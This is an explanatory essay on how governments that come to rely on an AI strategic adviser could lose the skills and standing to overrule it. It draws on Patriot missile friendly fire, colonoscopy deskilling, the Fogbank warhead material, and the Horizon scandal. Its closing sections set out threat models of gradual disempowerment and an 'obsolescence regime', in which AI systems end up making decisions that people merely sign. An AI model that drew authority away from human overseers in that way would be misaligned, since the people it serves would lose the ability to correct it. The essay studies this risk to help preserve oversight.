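Real crises tend to cluster, because one war or banking collapse can set off others. More leaders would therefore face none, and a few would face several. The calculation also counts only the chances to practise. A leader who unknowingly approves bad advice learns nothing from that crisis unless somebody later works out what went wrong.

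If the adviser were worse and needed overriding in a crisis about once a year, fewer than 1% of leaders who serve five years would leave office without ever overriding it. But relying on the adviser's mistakes for this practice would be a terrible way to train a government.

### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army's Patriot missile system shows what can happen when people rarely have to question a machine. Patriot uses radar to detect and track aircraft and missiles, and guides its own missiles to hit them. In automatic mode, it fires at any target that meets set conditions unless a person stops it. In semi-automatic mode, it identifies and ranks the threats, but a person decides whether to fire.

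During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Patriot missile system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The next day, an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Patriot had misidentified both aircraft it shot down.

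Kahn and colleagues trace the mistakes partly to the Army's choices. Its guidance from 2002 made automatic mode the default, which was reasonable against ballistic missiles because they leave very little time to decide. But critics said that crews learned through "rote drills" rather than by exercising judgment, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had given them confidence in the system. They came to react quickly, fire early and trust it without question.

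In some of the incidents, Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode, so the crew could have refused to fire, but a person confirmed the decision to fire at a target the system had misidentified. One researcher quoted by Kahn and colleagues concluded that with poorly trained staff, a semi-automatic system is "de facto a fully automated system". A cabinet that has to approve each of its adviser's recommendations could end up in the same position.

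Rote training may never have given the crews the skill to challenge the system, so they had not necessarily lost any. The crews were also only one cause. A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found a chain of human and technical failures, including unsuitable displays and software.

The US Navy has a very similar system, Aegis, but uses it differently. Several trained sailors help identify each radar contact, and they can do this by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned them that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be faulty, and said that their training would never end.

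This did not prevent the Navy's own disaster in 1988, when the crew of the Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, misread a correct display and shot down an Iranian airliner. Ministers who learned to be suspicious of an AI adviser could make the same kind of mistake and override a correct warning.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither approach is fail-safe. Their comparison can't show which is safer, because the Army and the Navy faced different threats and there were too few disasters to compare. But the two services gave people very different roles in operating nearly the same machine, so a reliable adviser doesn't have to leave its users unable to question it.

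### Doctors who lost their AI for a day

A Polish study of colonoscopies gives the most direct evidence that experienced professionals get worse at working without AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of skill is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four centres that introduced an AI detection system in late 2021. The system came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The paper compares examinations without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those on the "off" days in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

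Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may simply have been busier, and the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

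On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, still below their unaided rate before the system was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomized trials may therefore exaggerate the benefit of AI, by comparing it with doctors whose skills it has already weakened. But a busier clinic or a different mix of patients could also have lowered the rate, both with and without AI.

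Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost their skill. To rule out other trends over time, Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months, but this is an equally good reason to doubt that they lost their skill. The doctors may instead have become less attentive, as the researchers also suggest, citing an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. The difference matters for a government because officials who had only stopped paying attention could recover in a day if the adviser failed, which would be impossible if they had forgotten how to do the work.

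A longer study by Okumura and colleagues found no such decline. According to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an October 2025 editorial about the study, they followed doctors at a single centre for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Detection without AI did not get worse after the centre introduced it. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved, even when working unaided, and the others stayed about the same. In Poland, however, the centres with the highest starting rates had the largest drops. The Okumura team included developers of the AI system, but its study lasted much longer than the Polish one, so it gives serious reason to doubt that doctors inevitably lose skill.

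Medicine offers surprisingly little other direct evidence. More than 80% of American physicians now use AI in their work, according to a survey cited in the AAMC's *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?* Yet of the nine main studies Sánchez (2026) reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, which covers research on AI and diagnosis, only the Polish study tested doctors' unaided performance after they had used AI. He concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting any harm is. The skill tested in the Polish study, spotting growths on a screen, is also very different from deciding how to answer an ultimatum.

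### Skills that people never learn

*AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between losing a skill and never acquiring it. The second may be the greater danger for a government, because new leaders with a lot to learn take office every few years.

Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a study in which Anthropic researchers tested for this kind of failure in 52 software engineers. All of them did a basic coding task with instructions and web search, and the researchers prompted a random half to also use an AI assistant. In a quiz on what they had learned, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code.

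The study was small and covered one task, with a quiz straight afterwards, so it can't show whether the AI group would have caught up later. But because the researchers assigned people at random, it is better evidence of cause than the Polish study. The weakness it found matters most here, since a minister who can't find the error in a recommendation has no good reason to override it. A junior official who asks the AI adviser to write her first twenty briefing papers might produce better papers than her predecessors did and still learn less about what makes a paper wrong.

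People can also lose a skill completely if they don't use it for long enough. The same article describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, which looked at accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When the system was taken away, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Their situation is closer than the colonoscopies to what a government might face after ten years with an adviser, although routine accounting has rules that people can look up again.

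### Why Go players got better

Go players had a very different experience with machines that outclassed them. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how much each move raised or lowered the player's chance of winning, compared with the move the program would have made.

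The professionals made significantly better moves after superhuman programs appeared. They also tried new moves more often, and those new moves were better than earlier ones. Players may have memorised some openings the programs often play, but Shin and colleagues also found improvement when players departed from the programs' choices. This is also a before-and-after comparison, but it covers decades of earlier games rather than three months.

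Several conditions probably helped. Once strong programs became widely available, a player could go through a game afterwards, see at once which move was her worst, and try another to see how the program's estimate changed. The rules of professional play forbid help from a program during a game, so she had to find her own moves in the next one. The programmers with AI had help during the task, when they should have been learning.

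Go players studied to win without help, and they would lose games if they failed to learn. The Polish doctors were just getting through their patients, and nobody had asked them to use the AI to improve. Both groups worked alone some of the time, so that doesn't explain the difference by itself.

Politics offers these conditions only in part. Leaders can study past decisions through inquiries and archives, but no program can reliably tell a former prime minister how much a blockade reduced her chance of peace. If she asks the AI adviser that recommended the blockade, she is asking it to evaluate its own advice. Leaders also face no rule against getting help while making decisions. The adviser is always available, and a leader would find it hard to justify leaving it out of a decision that affects thousands of lives just to get some practice.

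Some political skills resemble Go in that people use their own judgment and quickly learn how well they did. A minister answers hostile questions in parliament herself and finds out the same day whether she convinced anyone. Officials forecasting next month's inflation can write down their own figure before seeing the AI's and soon learn which was closer. Ministers and officials could improve at these skills by studying with an AI system. Knowing when to overrule the adviser in a crisis is much harder to learn this way, because the next such crisis may come after everyone who handled the last one has left office.

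## How a government loses its own strategic competence

Strategic competence is a government's ability to analyse a situation and form options without its AI adviser. It can outlast several weak leaders in a row because a prime minister who has never faced a border war, for example, can ask officials who have.

Suppose a neighbouring country threatens to shut a gas pipeline in January. To respond well without the adviser, the foreign ministry needs four things:

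| Part of competence | In the pipeline dispute | How a government renews it |
|---|---|---|
| People | Analysts who know the neighbour's politics | Juniors work their way up under seniors |
| Records | Notes on the last dispute, including the options ministers rejected | Officials write down their reasons at the time |
| Working relations | An engineer at the energy ministry who will give a frank answer on a Sunday | Officials solve problems together |
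| Unwritten know-how | A sense of which of the ambassador's threats are serious | Juniors watch seniors, try it themselves and get corrected |

Records are the easiest of these to keep, but they are not much use alone. In *Conned*, Davies recalls that when he joined the Bank of England in 1994, it taught trainees to respect its walls of filing cabinets. He found that the files had hardly any relevance to policy, partly because officials avoided writing down anything a lawyer might find ten years later. Long-serving staff held the bank's real institutional memory, and an AI adviser that had read every file would have missed most of it. An adviser that takes the minutes of every meeting could record much more, unless officials start speaking frankly only outside meetings.

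### How junior officials learn

A junior analyst drafts a paper on a gas pipeline. Her head of unit crosses out the paragraph about the neighbouring country's president, because the president's brother-in-law, who runs the gas company, will make the decision. She then sits at the back of the meeting where the minister picks the option she ranked third, and hears why. After fifty papers, she makes few of the mistakes that her boss used to correct.

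An official learns by writing the papers her ministry needs, though the ministry never planned this as training. If the ministry no longer needs her to write them, the training stops without anyone deciding to cut it.

Suppose a junior official takes two days to write a draft and her boss spends three hours correcting it, while an AI adviser's draft takes a minute and needs an hour of correction. Her boss saves two hours by using the adviser, which is sensible on a busy day. But she would have learned from his corrections, including about personal connections such as who is whose brother-in-law. AI drafting tends to replace junior work first because that work is slow, written down and easy to check. Senior officials still have to phone engineers and negotiate with ambassadors, so for years the ministry seems to have lost nothing.

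*The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a two-week trial at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025. An AI system produced plans for a complex operational problem in less than a minute and scored 97% for viability, while human planners took about 19 minutes and scored 48%. The supplier had cleaned up the data beforehand, and one operator called the system's output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish.

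Richards and Arrington want AI to shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information, while officers continue to coordinate that information and answer for it. They recognise that a small staff may cope badly if it loses a section chief during a crisis. The slower danger that Bainbridge described also applies. Today's planners can finish an 80% solution because they learned to produce whole plans themselves, and planners who never learn to do so may lack that ability.

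### A stock model

Suppose a foreign service has 100 experienced strategists. Each year 10% of them leave and 10 juniors finish learning the job, so the number stays at 100. The service then adopts an AI adviser and trains only 5 a year. After *t* years it has:

strategists = 50 + 50 × 0.9^t

| Years since the change | Experienced strategists |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 95 |
| 5 | 80 |
| 10 | 67 |
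| 20 | 56 |
| Eventually | 50 |

The number of strategists falls too slowly to alarm anyone. The service loses 5 in the first year and about 2 in the tenth, which looks like ordinary turnover. One common measure, the strategists' average time since qualifying, even improves from 9 years to almost 11 in the first five years, because there are fewer newcomers to pull it down. A service that is failing to replace its strategists would therefore look at first like the smaller staff with more expertise per officer that Richards and Arrington hope for.

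If, after a decade, the service goes back to training 10 strategists a year, it has 89 ten years later and 96 after twenty. These figures are optimistic, because the 67 remaining strategists would have to teach as many juniors as 100 used to. If each could teach only as many as before, the service would train 6.7 a year and lose 6.7 a year, so the number would stay at 67.

The model also ignores how long the job takes to learn. If it takes ten years, halving recruitment has no effect on the number of experienced strategists for the first ten, because people recruited before the cut are still becoming experienced. Suppose the service notices in year 15, when it has 80 experienced strategists left, and immediately restores recruitment. The number keeps falling, to 60 in year 25, and doesn't return to 90 until about year 38, when someone who joined at 22 in the year of the cut would be 60.

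These numbers are invented, and they measure headcount rather than ability. Fifty strategists with a good AI adviser might well produce better work than 100 without one. The loss matters when the adviser is unavailable or wrong, or when someone has to argue against its advice. A government can also rebuild faster by hiring from universities or bringing back retirees, though a professor who knows the neighbour's history may not know which officials to contact at the energy ministry.

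### Governments that relied on consultants

Governments have handed over analysis before. In their book *The Big Con* (2023), Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington argue that consulting firms have hollowed out the governments that depend on them. In *How Consultants Mangle Government*, Mazzucato told Green that when a government stops doing core work, it stops learning from it, and so needs the consultants even more next time. She served on Italy's Covid-19 recovery team, where at one point 13 people from McKinsey were in the room, taking notes for free. She believes firms do this to win later contracts. AI tools often arrive similarly, as a cheap way to summarise meetings.

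Some of the skills that governments lost were quite basic. Davies, reviewing the book, mentions a British transport department that could not run a tender and a Danish tax agency that could not update its own computer systems.

Denmark noticed its reliance on consultants partly because of the bills. A new government audited its use of consultants in 2019 and decided to halve the spending. It also set up an in-house consultancy so that ministries would not suddenly lack capacity. Britain tried an in-house consultancy too, but abandoned it because it struggled to match the range of the outside firms, according to The Irish Times' *Mariana Mazzucato* (2023). A ministry rebuilding its own analysis after years with an AI adviser would have the same difficulty, since its new team would be worse than the adviser at first. If the adviser is cheap, there will also be no large bill to prompt an audit.

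The book's critics have a fair complaint about its evidence. Morris (2023), in *Review*, calls the book deliberately polemical and says it selects evidence to drive its argument. He suggests that consultants may sometimes have strengthened governments. Davies, who sometimes works as a consultant, gives the example of Estonia, where a capable state hired outside experts to build its online services faster. He also defends consultants who repeat what a client's staff already know, because the staff may have been unable to get their bosses to listen. An AI adviser could similarly help a junior official with a good idea get a hearing from superiors.

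Researchers have measured some of the effects in English hospitals. Between 2008 and 2013, a sample of 120 National Health Service trusts spent an average of £1.2 million a year each on consultants. PolicyBristol, a University of Bristol blog, reports that hiring them was associated with lower efficiency later. *The management consultancy effect* (2021), based on four years of data, also links the use of consultants to inflated demand for their services. But the link with inefficiency may arise because badly run hospitals hire more consultants and stay badly run. Efficiency is also a poor measure of whether managers could still do the work themselves, so the studies only partly test Mazzucato and Collington's claim.

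Morris adds that when consultants know much more than their client, the client can't judge whether the advice is any good. The same applies to AI advisers, so a government needs some strategic competence just to decide whether it can safely rely on one.

### Forgetting how to build a bomb

Nuclear weapons design is a better-documented case of lost know-how. Around 1990, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed designers at the two main American weapons laboratories. The designers had the world's fastest computers and programs of up to a million lines, but insisted that these did not replace judgment. One had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and failed. MacKenzie writes in *Knowing Machines* that a new designer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. Younger designers took their computer results to seniors with experience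 of real tests, who told them what to trust. The interviewees estimated that the country had only 50 to 70 good designers in the late 1980s.

A written description of the bomb was of little help to other countries. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed account of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists tried to copy it, with Stalin's full support, and still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain took five, although more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed the bomb.

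MacKenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), conclude that if nuclear weapons designers died without training successors, their unwritten knowledge would be lost, and others could recover it only by a process much like inventing the bomb again. The time the Soviet Union took to build its bomb is weak evidence for this, because it had to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by war, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. MacKenzie also warns that the American designers had an interest in making their judgment sound irreplaceable, because some of them were fighting a ban on nuclear tests. A ministry's experienced strategists have a similar interest in sounding irreplaceable when they warn about AI.

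The United States later lost some of this know-how itself. In 2000 it began refurbishing the W76, a submarine-launched warhead containing a secret material codenamed Fogbank. GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in 2009 that the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge, had made Fogbank in the 1980s but kept few records of how. Almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left, and most of the production facilities were gone.

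The agency listed Fogbank among the programme's highest risks from the start. It planned to build a new plant early, practise in a small pilot plant and develop a substitute material. But the new plant opened about a year late, and the agency moved money from the pilot plant to other programmes. It dropped the substitute partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again, although an internal report on an earlier warhead had included a warning against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

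In March 2007 the agency found that its final batches were faulty. It later worked out why, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which draws on an account from Los Alamos. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, and the material they made was purer than the original. An impurity in the original turned out to be essential, so they had to put it back.

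The first refurbished warhead was a year late, and the problems cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant ready during the delay. The total was only about 2% of the programme's estimated cost.

Some dispute that lost expertise was to blame. In *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*, the agency's spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the agency had not lost its crucial skills, though he called training a new generation "an ongoing concern". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, instead read GAO's report as evidence of terrible management. The report supports both explanations, because the loss of know-how created the risk and managers wasted seven years of warning about it.

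A foreign ministry might get no warning that it is losing its strategic judgment. The US nuclear weapons agency could test a batch of Fogbank, a warhead material it had forgotten how to make, and see that it was bad, but nobody can test a ministry's sense of which threats are serious until somebody makes a threat. Strategic know-how also goes out of date, so some of what a ministry forgets would soon have been useless anyway, but it still needs people who can learn new things, such as how the next ambassador behaves.

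### Are governments cutting strategists because of AI?

The United States has recently cut many of the staff who do this work, but mostly for reasons other than AI. In May 2025 the White House put more than 100 National Security Council staff on leave. In July the State Department dismissed more than 1,300 people, including 246 Foreign Service officers. The Director of National Intelligence announced in August that she would shrink her office by over 40%. The press reported in May that the CIA planned to cut about 1,200 posts over several years, partly by hiring fewer people. The administration presented these cuts mainly as a way to streamline a bloated bureaucracy and match staff to its priorities.

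In the stock model, a cut in hiring does more lasting damage than a single round of dismissals. If the service dismisses 10 of its 100 strategists but keeps training 10 a year, it is back to 94 after five years and 97 after ten. If it instead dismisses no one but halves its intake, it has 80 after five years and 67 after ten. So the CIA's plan to hire less could matter more than its size suggests if it leaves junior analyst posts empty for a long time.

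Staff cuts made for other reasons can also lead to dependence on AI. A desk that has lost three of its five analysts will use an AI adviser to get its papers out on time. If a later government wants to restore the posts, the finance ministry can reply that the desk seems to be managing without them.

There is little public evidence that AI itself has led a foreign ministry or intelligence service to hire fewer junior staff. In the American military, smaller AI-enabled staffs are still largely a proposal, and Richards and Arrington want the Pentagon to try one in a single headquarters first.

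Several writers fear that the military will lose its judgment anyway. Emelia Probasco, who co-wrote the comparison of the Patriot and Aegis missile systems, argued in *Foreign Affairs* on 20 August 2026 that AI could hollow out the US military. CSET's *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026), a notice from the research centre where she works, describes her subject as the effect of AI on military decision-making and human judgment, particularly as the Pentagon builds more capable systems into operations and training. Training connects her argument to the model. An army that uses AI only in operations still produces officers who have learned to plan, but it may not if AI also does the planning in exercises.

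Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, make a similar case, drawing on the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz. He valued *coup d'œil*, a commander's ability to take in a whole situation quickly. They argue that this ability develops through practice, and that AI erodes it by encouraging deference and giving everyone the same model to think with. Both arguments are about AI's likely effects and are not measurements of officers who trained with it.

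A shortage of people who can judge AI systems is already visible. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that the Pentagon now has to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release. In May 2026 it raised the number of AI suppliers approved for its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in the staff and facilities needed to evaluate them. Kane and Chaudhry support faster adoption and think many of the old barriers needed to be removed, but they worry that the Pentagon will use systems before anyone has found out how they fail.

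A buyer that lacks expertise can be slow to raise problems. GAO found that the Air Force officer assigned to oversee the nuclear agency's refurbishment of another weapon, the B61 bomb, did not have the technical or managerial skills for the job. The Air Force raised no concerns about missing tests until most of the testing was over.

### AI as a teacher of strategists

AI could also train more strategists than governments ever have. A serious war game needs experts to play each side and can take months to prepare, so a junior diplomat may take part in only a few. An AI system could play a neighbouring country's president and let her try a threat, then return to the same point so she can try an offer. She could practise on a hundred simulated pipeline crises before facing a real one. The system could also give her feedback on her drafts when her head of unit is unavailable.

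The best evidence that this could work comes from schools, where the results depended on how the tutor behaved. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a mathematics tutor with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken alone. Students with a version that gave hints instead of answers did 127% better in practice and about as well as the students without AI in the exam. The hints prevented the harm, but the practice gains did not carry over. Newer models may teach better than GPT-4.

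Mathematics also has right answers that a tutor can be given in advance. In a war game, a junior diplomat learns from how the other side reacts, and an AI opponent may react in ways that a real president would not. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared 214 national security experts with language models in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts, but differed significantly on some actions and could be more aggressive. A trainee who practised only against such models might learn to expect an attack where a person would stall. Models have improved greatly since that 2024 experiment, but they have not necessarily become more realistic opponents.

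None of this shows whether strategists who train with AI handle real crises better, and there may never be enough crises to tell. A ministry could more easily test their everyday work. It could let half of a year's recruits use AI to write their papers and have the other half write their own, with an AI tutor that only asks questions and criticises. After two years, both groups could write papers without help, and senior officials could compare them without knowing who wrote which. The recruits with the tutor would probably cost more during those two years, because their papers would take longer and a head of unit would still have to brief them.

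## Why an established adviser is hard to overrule

A government that has lost most of its strategists can still lawfully reject its AI adviser's recommendation, and officials must carry out the leader's decision. The practical ability to overrule the adviser is harder to keep, because the leader has to find a reason to disagree, win over enough of her cabinet, and have a workable alternative in time to use it.

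Suppose a rival's coastguard seizes three fishing boats, and the adviser recommends sending a frigate to escort the rest of the fleet. The prime minister wants to negotiate because she thinks the frigate will start a fight. No law stops her from overruling the adviser, but she may be unable to show that its recommendation is wrong. Her cabinet may expect her to justify negotiating without asking anyone to justify sending the frigate. There may be nobody left to write a negotiating plan, and ministers may fear that the rival will seize more boats in the meantime.

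Some difficulty in overruling an adviser is useful, because a leader who disagrees with a more accurate adviser is usually wrong. The difficulty does harm when it also stops her from overruling the adviser in cases where she is right.

### Showing that the advice is wrong

The prime minister can't work through all the ship movements and intercepted calls behind the recommendation in an evening, just as Bainbridge's plant operator couldn't check his computer's reasoning. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, warn that AI decision-making in government may become too complex for people to review meaningfully, and that any review may depend on more AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly predicts that institutions will turn to AI auditors as people find AI systems' work and audit trails harder to supervise. If the auditing system also recommends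 the frigate, the prime minister would have to overrule two systems instead of one.

In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, AI researcher Ajeya Cotra described a dilemma for AI companies that plan to use AI in their own safety work. If they check everything, they slow themselves down, and if they don't, they give the AI systems the power to take over. A cabinet faces a similar but easier choice because it can limit its checks to its biggest decisions, but those are often the hardest to check.

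However, a leader can reject advice without showing that it is wrong. She only needs a good reason to distrust it this time, which she can get by knowing how the system fails. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false, had this kind of knowledge.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, where computers processed signals from satellites monitoring American missile fields. The system reported one launch and then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov's job was to report to his superiors, and he told them it was a false alarm. He had no authority to launch missiles himself.

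Petrov was an engineer who had helped write the warning system's instructions, and he knew that the military had rushed the system into service with faults. His training had led him to expect hundreds of missiles in an American first strike, so a warning of five made little sense. The warning had also passed the system's many checks suspiciously fast, and the staff watching the satellite images could see no missile. Ground radar could not yet help because it detected missiles only once they came over the horizon.

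The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov did not know this, and he later put his confidence that night at about 50-50. He had not shown that the warning was wrong, but he knew enough about the system to doubt it. An officer who understood missiles but not the warning system would have had less reason to doubt the warning. Similarly, the prime minister might know that the adviser overestimated this rival's willingness to back down in the last two disputes, or that the adviser's ship data is a day old. Knowing this takes much less work than repeating the adviser's analysis, though somebody has to keep track of its mistakes and tell her about them.

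Petrov's success can't show that overrides are usually right. No country has ever launched a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union or the United States, so an officer who dismissed every warning without thinking would have a perfect record too.

People have also dismissed correct warnings for sensible reasons. On 7 December 1941, two radar operators in Hawaii reported a large group of approaching aircraft. Like Petrov, Lieutenant Kermit Tyler had a plausible explanation for what the machine showed, because he knew that American bombers were due from California that morning. He told the operators not to worry about the aircraft, which were Japanese and on their way to bomb Pearl Harbor.

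### Who has to prove the case

When neither side can prove that it is right, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. A new adviser's supporters have to show that it deserves trust, but after years of good advice, the burden shifts to anyone who wants to depart from that advice. By then officials may also have dropped their checks on its advice, as *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) predicts. An official who wants to restore the checks will need to point to a recent mistake, which she is less likely to find without them.

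Nobody can prove that either plan for the fishing dispute will work, so whichever side has to prove its case will lose the argument. If the cabinet treats the frigate as the default, the prime minister has to prove that negotiation would succeed, and she will lose even though she speaks up. The fear of blame is a separate problem, because it makes officials keep their doubts to themselves.

The British Post Office scandal shows how much harm can result when a person who disputes a computer bears the burden of proof. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, began to find shortfalls they could not explain. The Post Office told them to make up the missing money and prosecuted many for theft or false accounting.

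Before 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule on the Law Commission's advice, and courts then presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. But most of the evidence about faults in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, was in records held by Fujitsu and the Post Office, and a sub-postmaster who didn't know what had gone wrong could hardly say which records to ask for.

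Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called the Post Office's helpline 91 times about his shortfalls. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000. In 2007 a judge held that because Castleton had signed the branch's accounts, he had to show they were wrong. He had no lawyer and could not do it. He lost, and the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000 bankrupted him. In this civil case the burden of proof came from his signature rather than from the presumption about computers, which makes it a closer parallel for ministers who sign what an adviser recommends.

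Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon, and some went to prison. A public inquiry reported in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. The sub-postmasters made little progress until 555 of them sued together and obtained the internal records. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls.

In 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing most of the remaining convictions, but the law did not change the presumption. Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming it. The ministry suggested separating evidence that software generates from material that a device records, such as photographs and text messages. Stricter rules could then apply to a system like Horizon without requiring an expert witness for every text message.

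The presumption is useful because without it, every speeding driver could make the prosecution prove that the camera's software was sound. A cabinet that treated each recommendation as unproven would likewise have to redo all the adviser's work. A prime minister also has much more power than Castleton had, because she can order her officials to hand over the adviser's records and insist on access to them in the supplier's contract. A junior official who doubts the adviser is in a position closer to Castleton's. An accounting error leaves a trail of transactions, but there may be no record that could show an adviser has misjudged a rival's pride.

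### Someone to write the alternative

If the prime minister rejects the frigate, getting the boats back still takes people who know what the rival would accept, what the law of the sea allows and whom to phone. The number of such people can fall for years without alarming anyone, as in the example of the foreign service that halved its training. Kulveit and colleagues describe a related problem in the economy, "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. A ministry could likewise stop hiring maritime negotiators because it expects next year's AI adviser to do their work, and then find that the adviser can't.

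On 1 August 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany found that his legal power over the army was of little use without a plan. Germany was about to fight France and Russia, and its army was preparing to attack in the west first. When a message from London seemed to suggest that Britain would keep France out of the war, the Kaiser, as supreme commander, told Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. The General Staff had stopped updating its plan for an eastern deployment the year before. That night it became clear that Britain had made no such offer, and the Kaiser let the western attack go ahead.

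Moltke may have been wrong. General Hermann von Staab, who had run the General Staff's railway section, later argued in a book that the railways could have taken four of Germany's seven armies east by 15 August. The Kaiser had no way to check Moltke's claim. When only one group can write plans, a leader also depends on that group to tell her whether another plan is possible.

An AI adviser has an advantage over Moltke because it has no career invested in the frigate and can give the prime minister a negotiating plan within a minute of her asking. That largely solves the problem of drafting, but she still needs someone to judge whether the plan is any good, and the adviser has already ranked negotiation below the frigate. She could ask an ally, a university or a retired ambassador if the matter isn't too secret and they can answer in time.

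### Rivals who will not wait

Even a leader with a good alternative may feel that she can't afford the time to consider it. Cotra, in *What we're doing here*, the opening post of her blog *Planned Obsolescence*, set out to think ahead to a future in which AI makes all the most important decisions. She calls one version of this future the "obsolescence regime", in which people who refuse to rely on AI can't compete with those who do. Applied to governments, the argument runs as follows:

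1. AI systems become better and faster than people at planning, including in war and diplomacy.
2. Governments that follow AI advice therefore do better than governments that don't.
3. Human review makes decisions slower or worse, so governments that review less do better still.
4. Leaders see this and cut back on review, even if all of them would prefer to keep it.
5. AI systems end up making the decisions, though people still sign them.

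*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar process, in which managers hand over decisions "not because anyone consciously aims to surrender authority" but because refusing would put them at a disadvantage. It adds that a government can't easily reverse course once its military depends on AI, because removing the AI would leave its forces outmatched.

AI's success in forecasting contests gives some support to the first premise. The third is more doubtful, because it depends on what a delay costs. Suppose an adviser is wrong in 5% of decisions, a bad decision costs the country 100 units, and a day's review catches 40% of the mistakes without rejecting any good advice. On average, the review saves:

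0.05 × 0.4 × 100 = 2 units per decision

If a day's delay does more than 2 units of harm, the government does better without the review. If the adviser improves until it is wrong only 1% of the time, the review prevents just 0.4 units of harm on average, so even a fairly harmless delay isn't worth it. But if a mistake could start a nuclear war and is counted as 100,000 units of harm, the review prevents 400 units on average, even with the better adviser.

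Competition is therefore a poor reason to skip review when a government is reforming pensions, since no rival gains much from a week's delay. It is a better reason in the fishing dispute, and a much better one when missiles may have been launched, though a mistake then would also do far more harm. Leaders also act on what they expect their rivals to do, so two governments could each abandon review because each wrongly believed the other already had.

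The argument's step from using AI to deferring to it is also too quick. A government might need an AI adviser to keep up with its rivals and still gain from rejecting some of the advice, particularly if those rivals can predict it.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues make a broader argument about whole societies, in which competition between states is one cause among several. No AI system has to seek power for the argument to work. It has six premises:

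1. Economies, cultures and states currently serve people's interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they depend on people's work. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and some of them can refuse orders.
3. If AI does this work instead, people lose much of their influence.
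4. Where institutions already reward harmful outcomes, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Problems spread between institutions. Companies that grow rich from AI can lobby the state against limiting it, for example.
6. If this continues for long enough, people will no longer be able to influence what happens to them.

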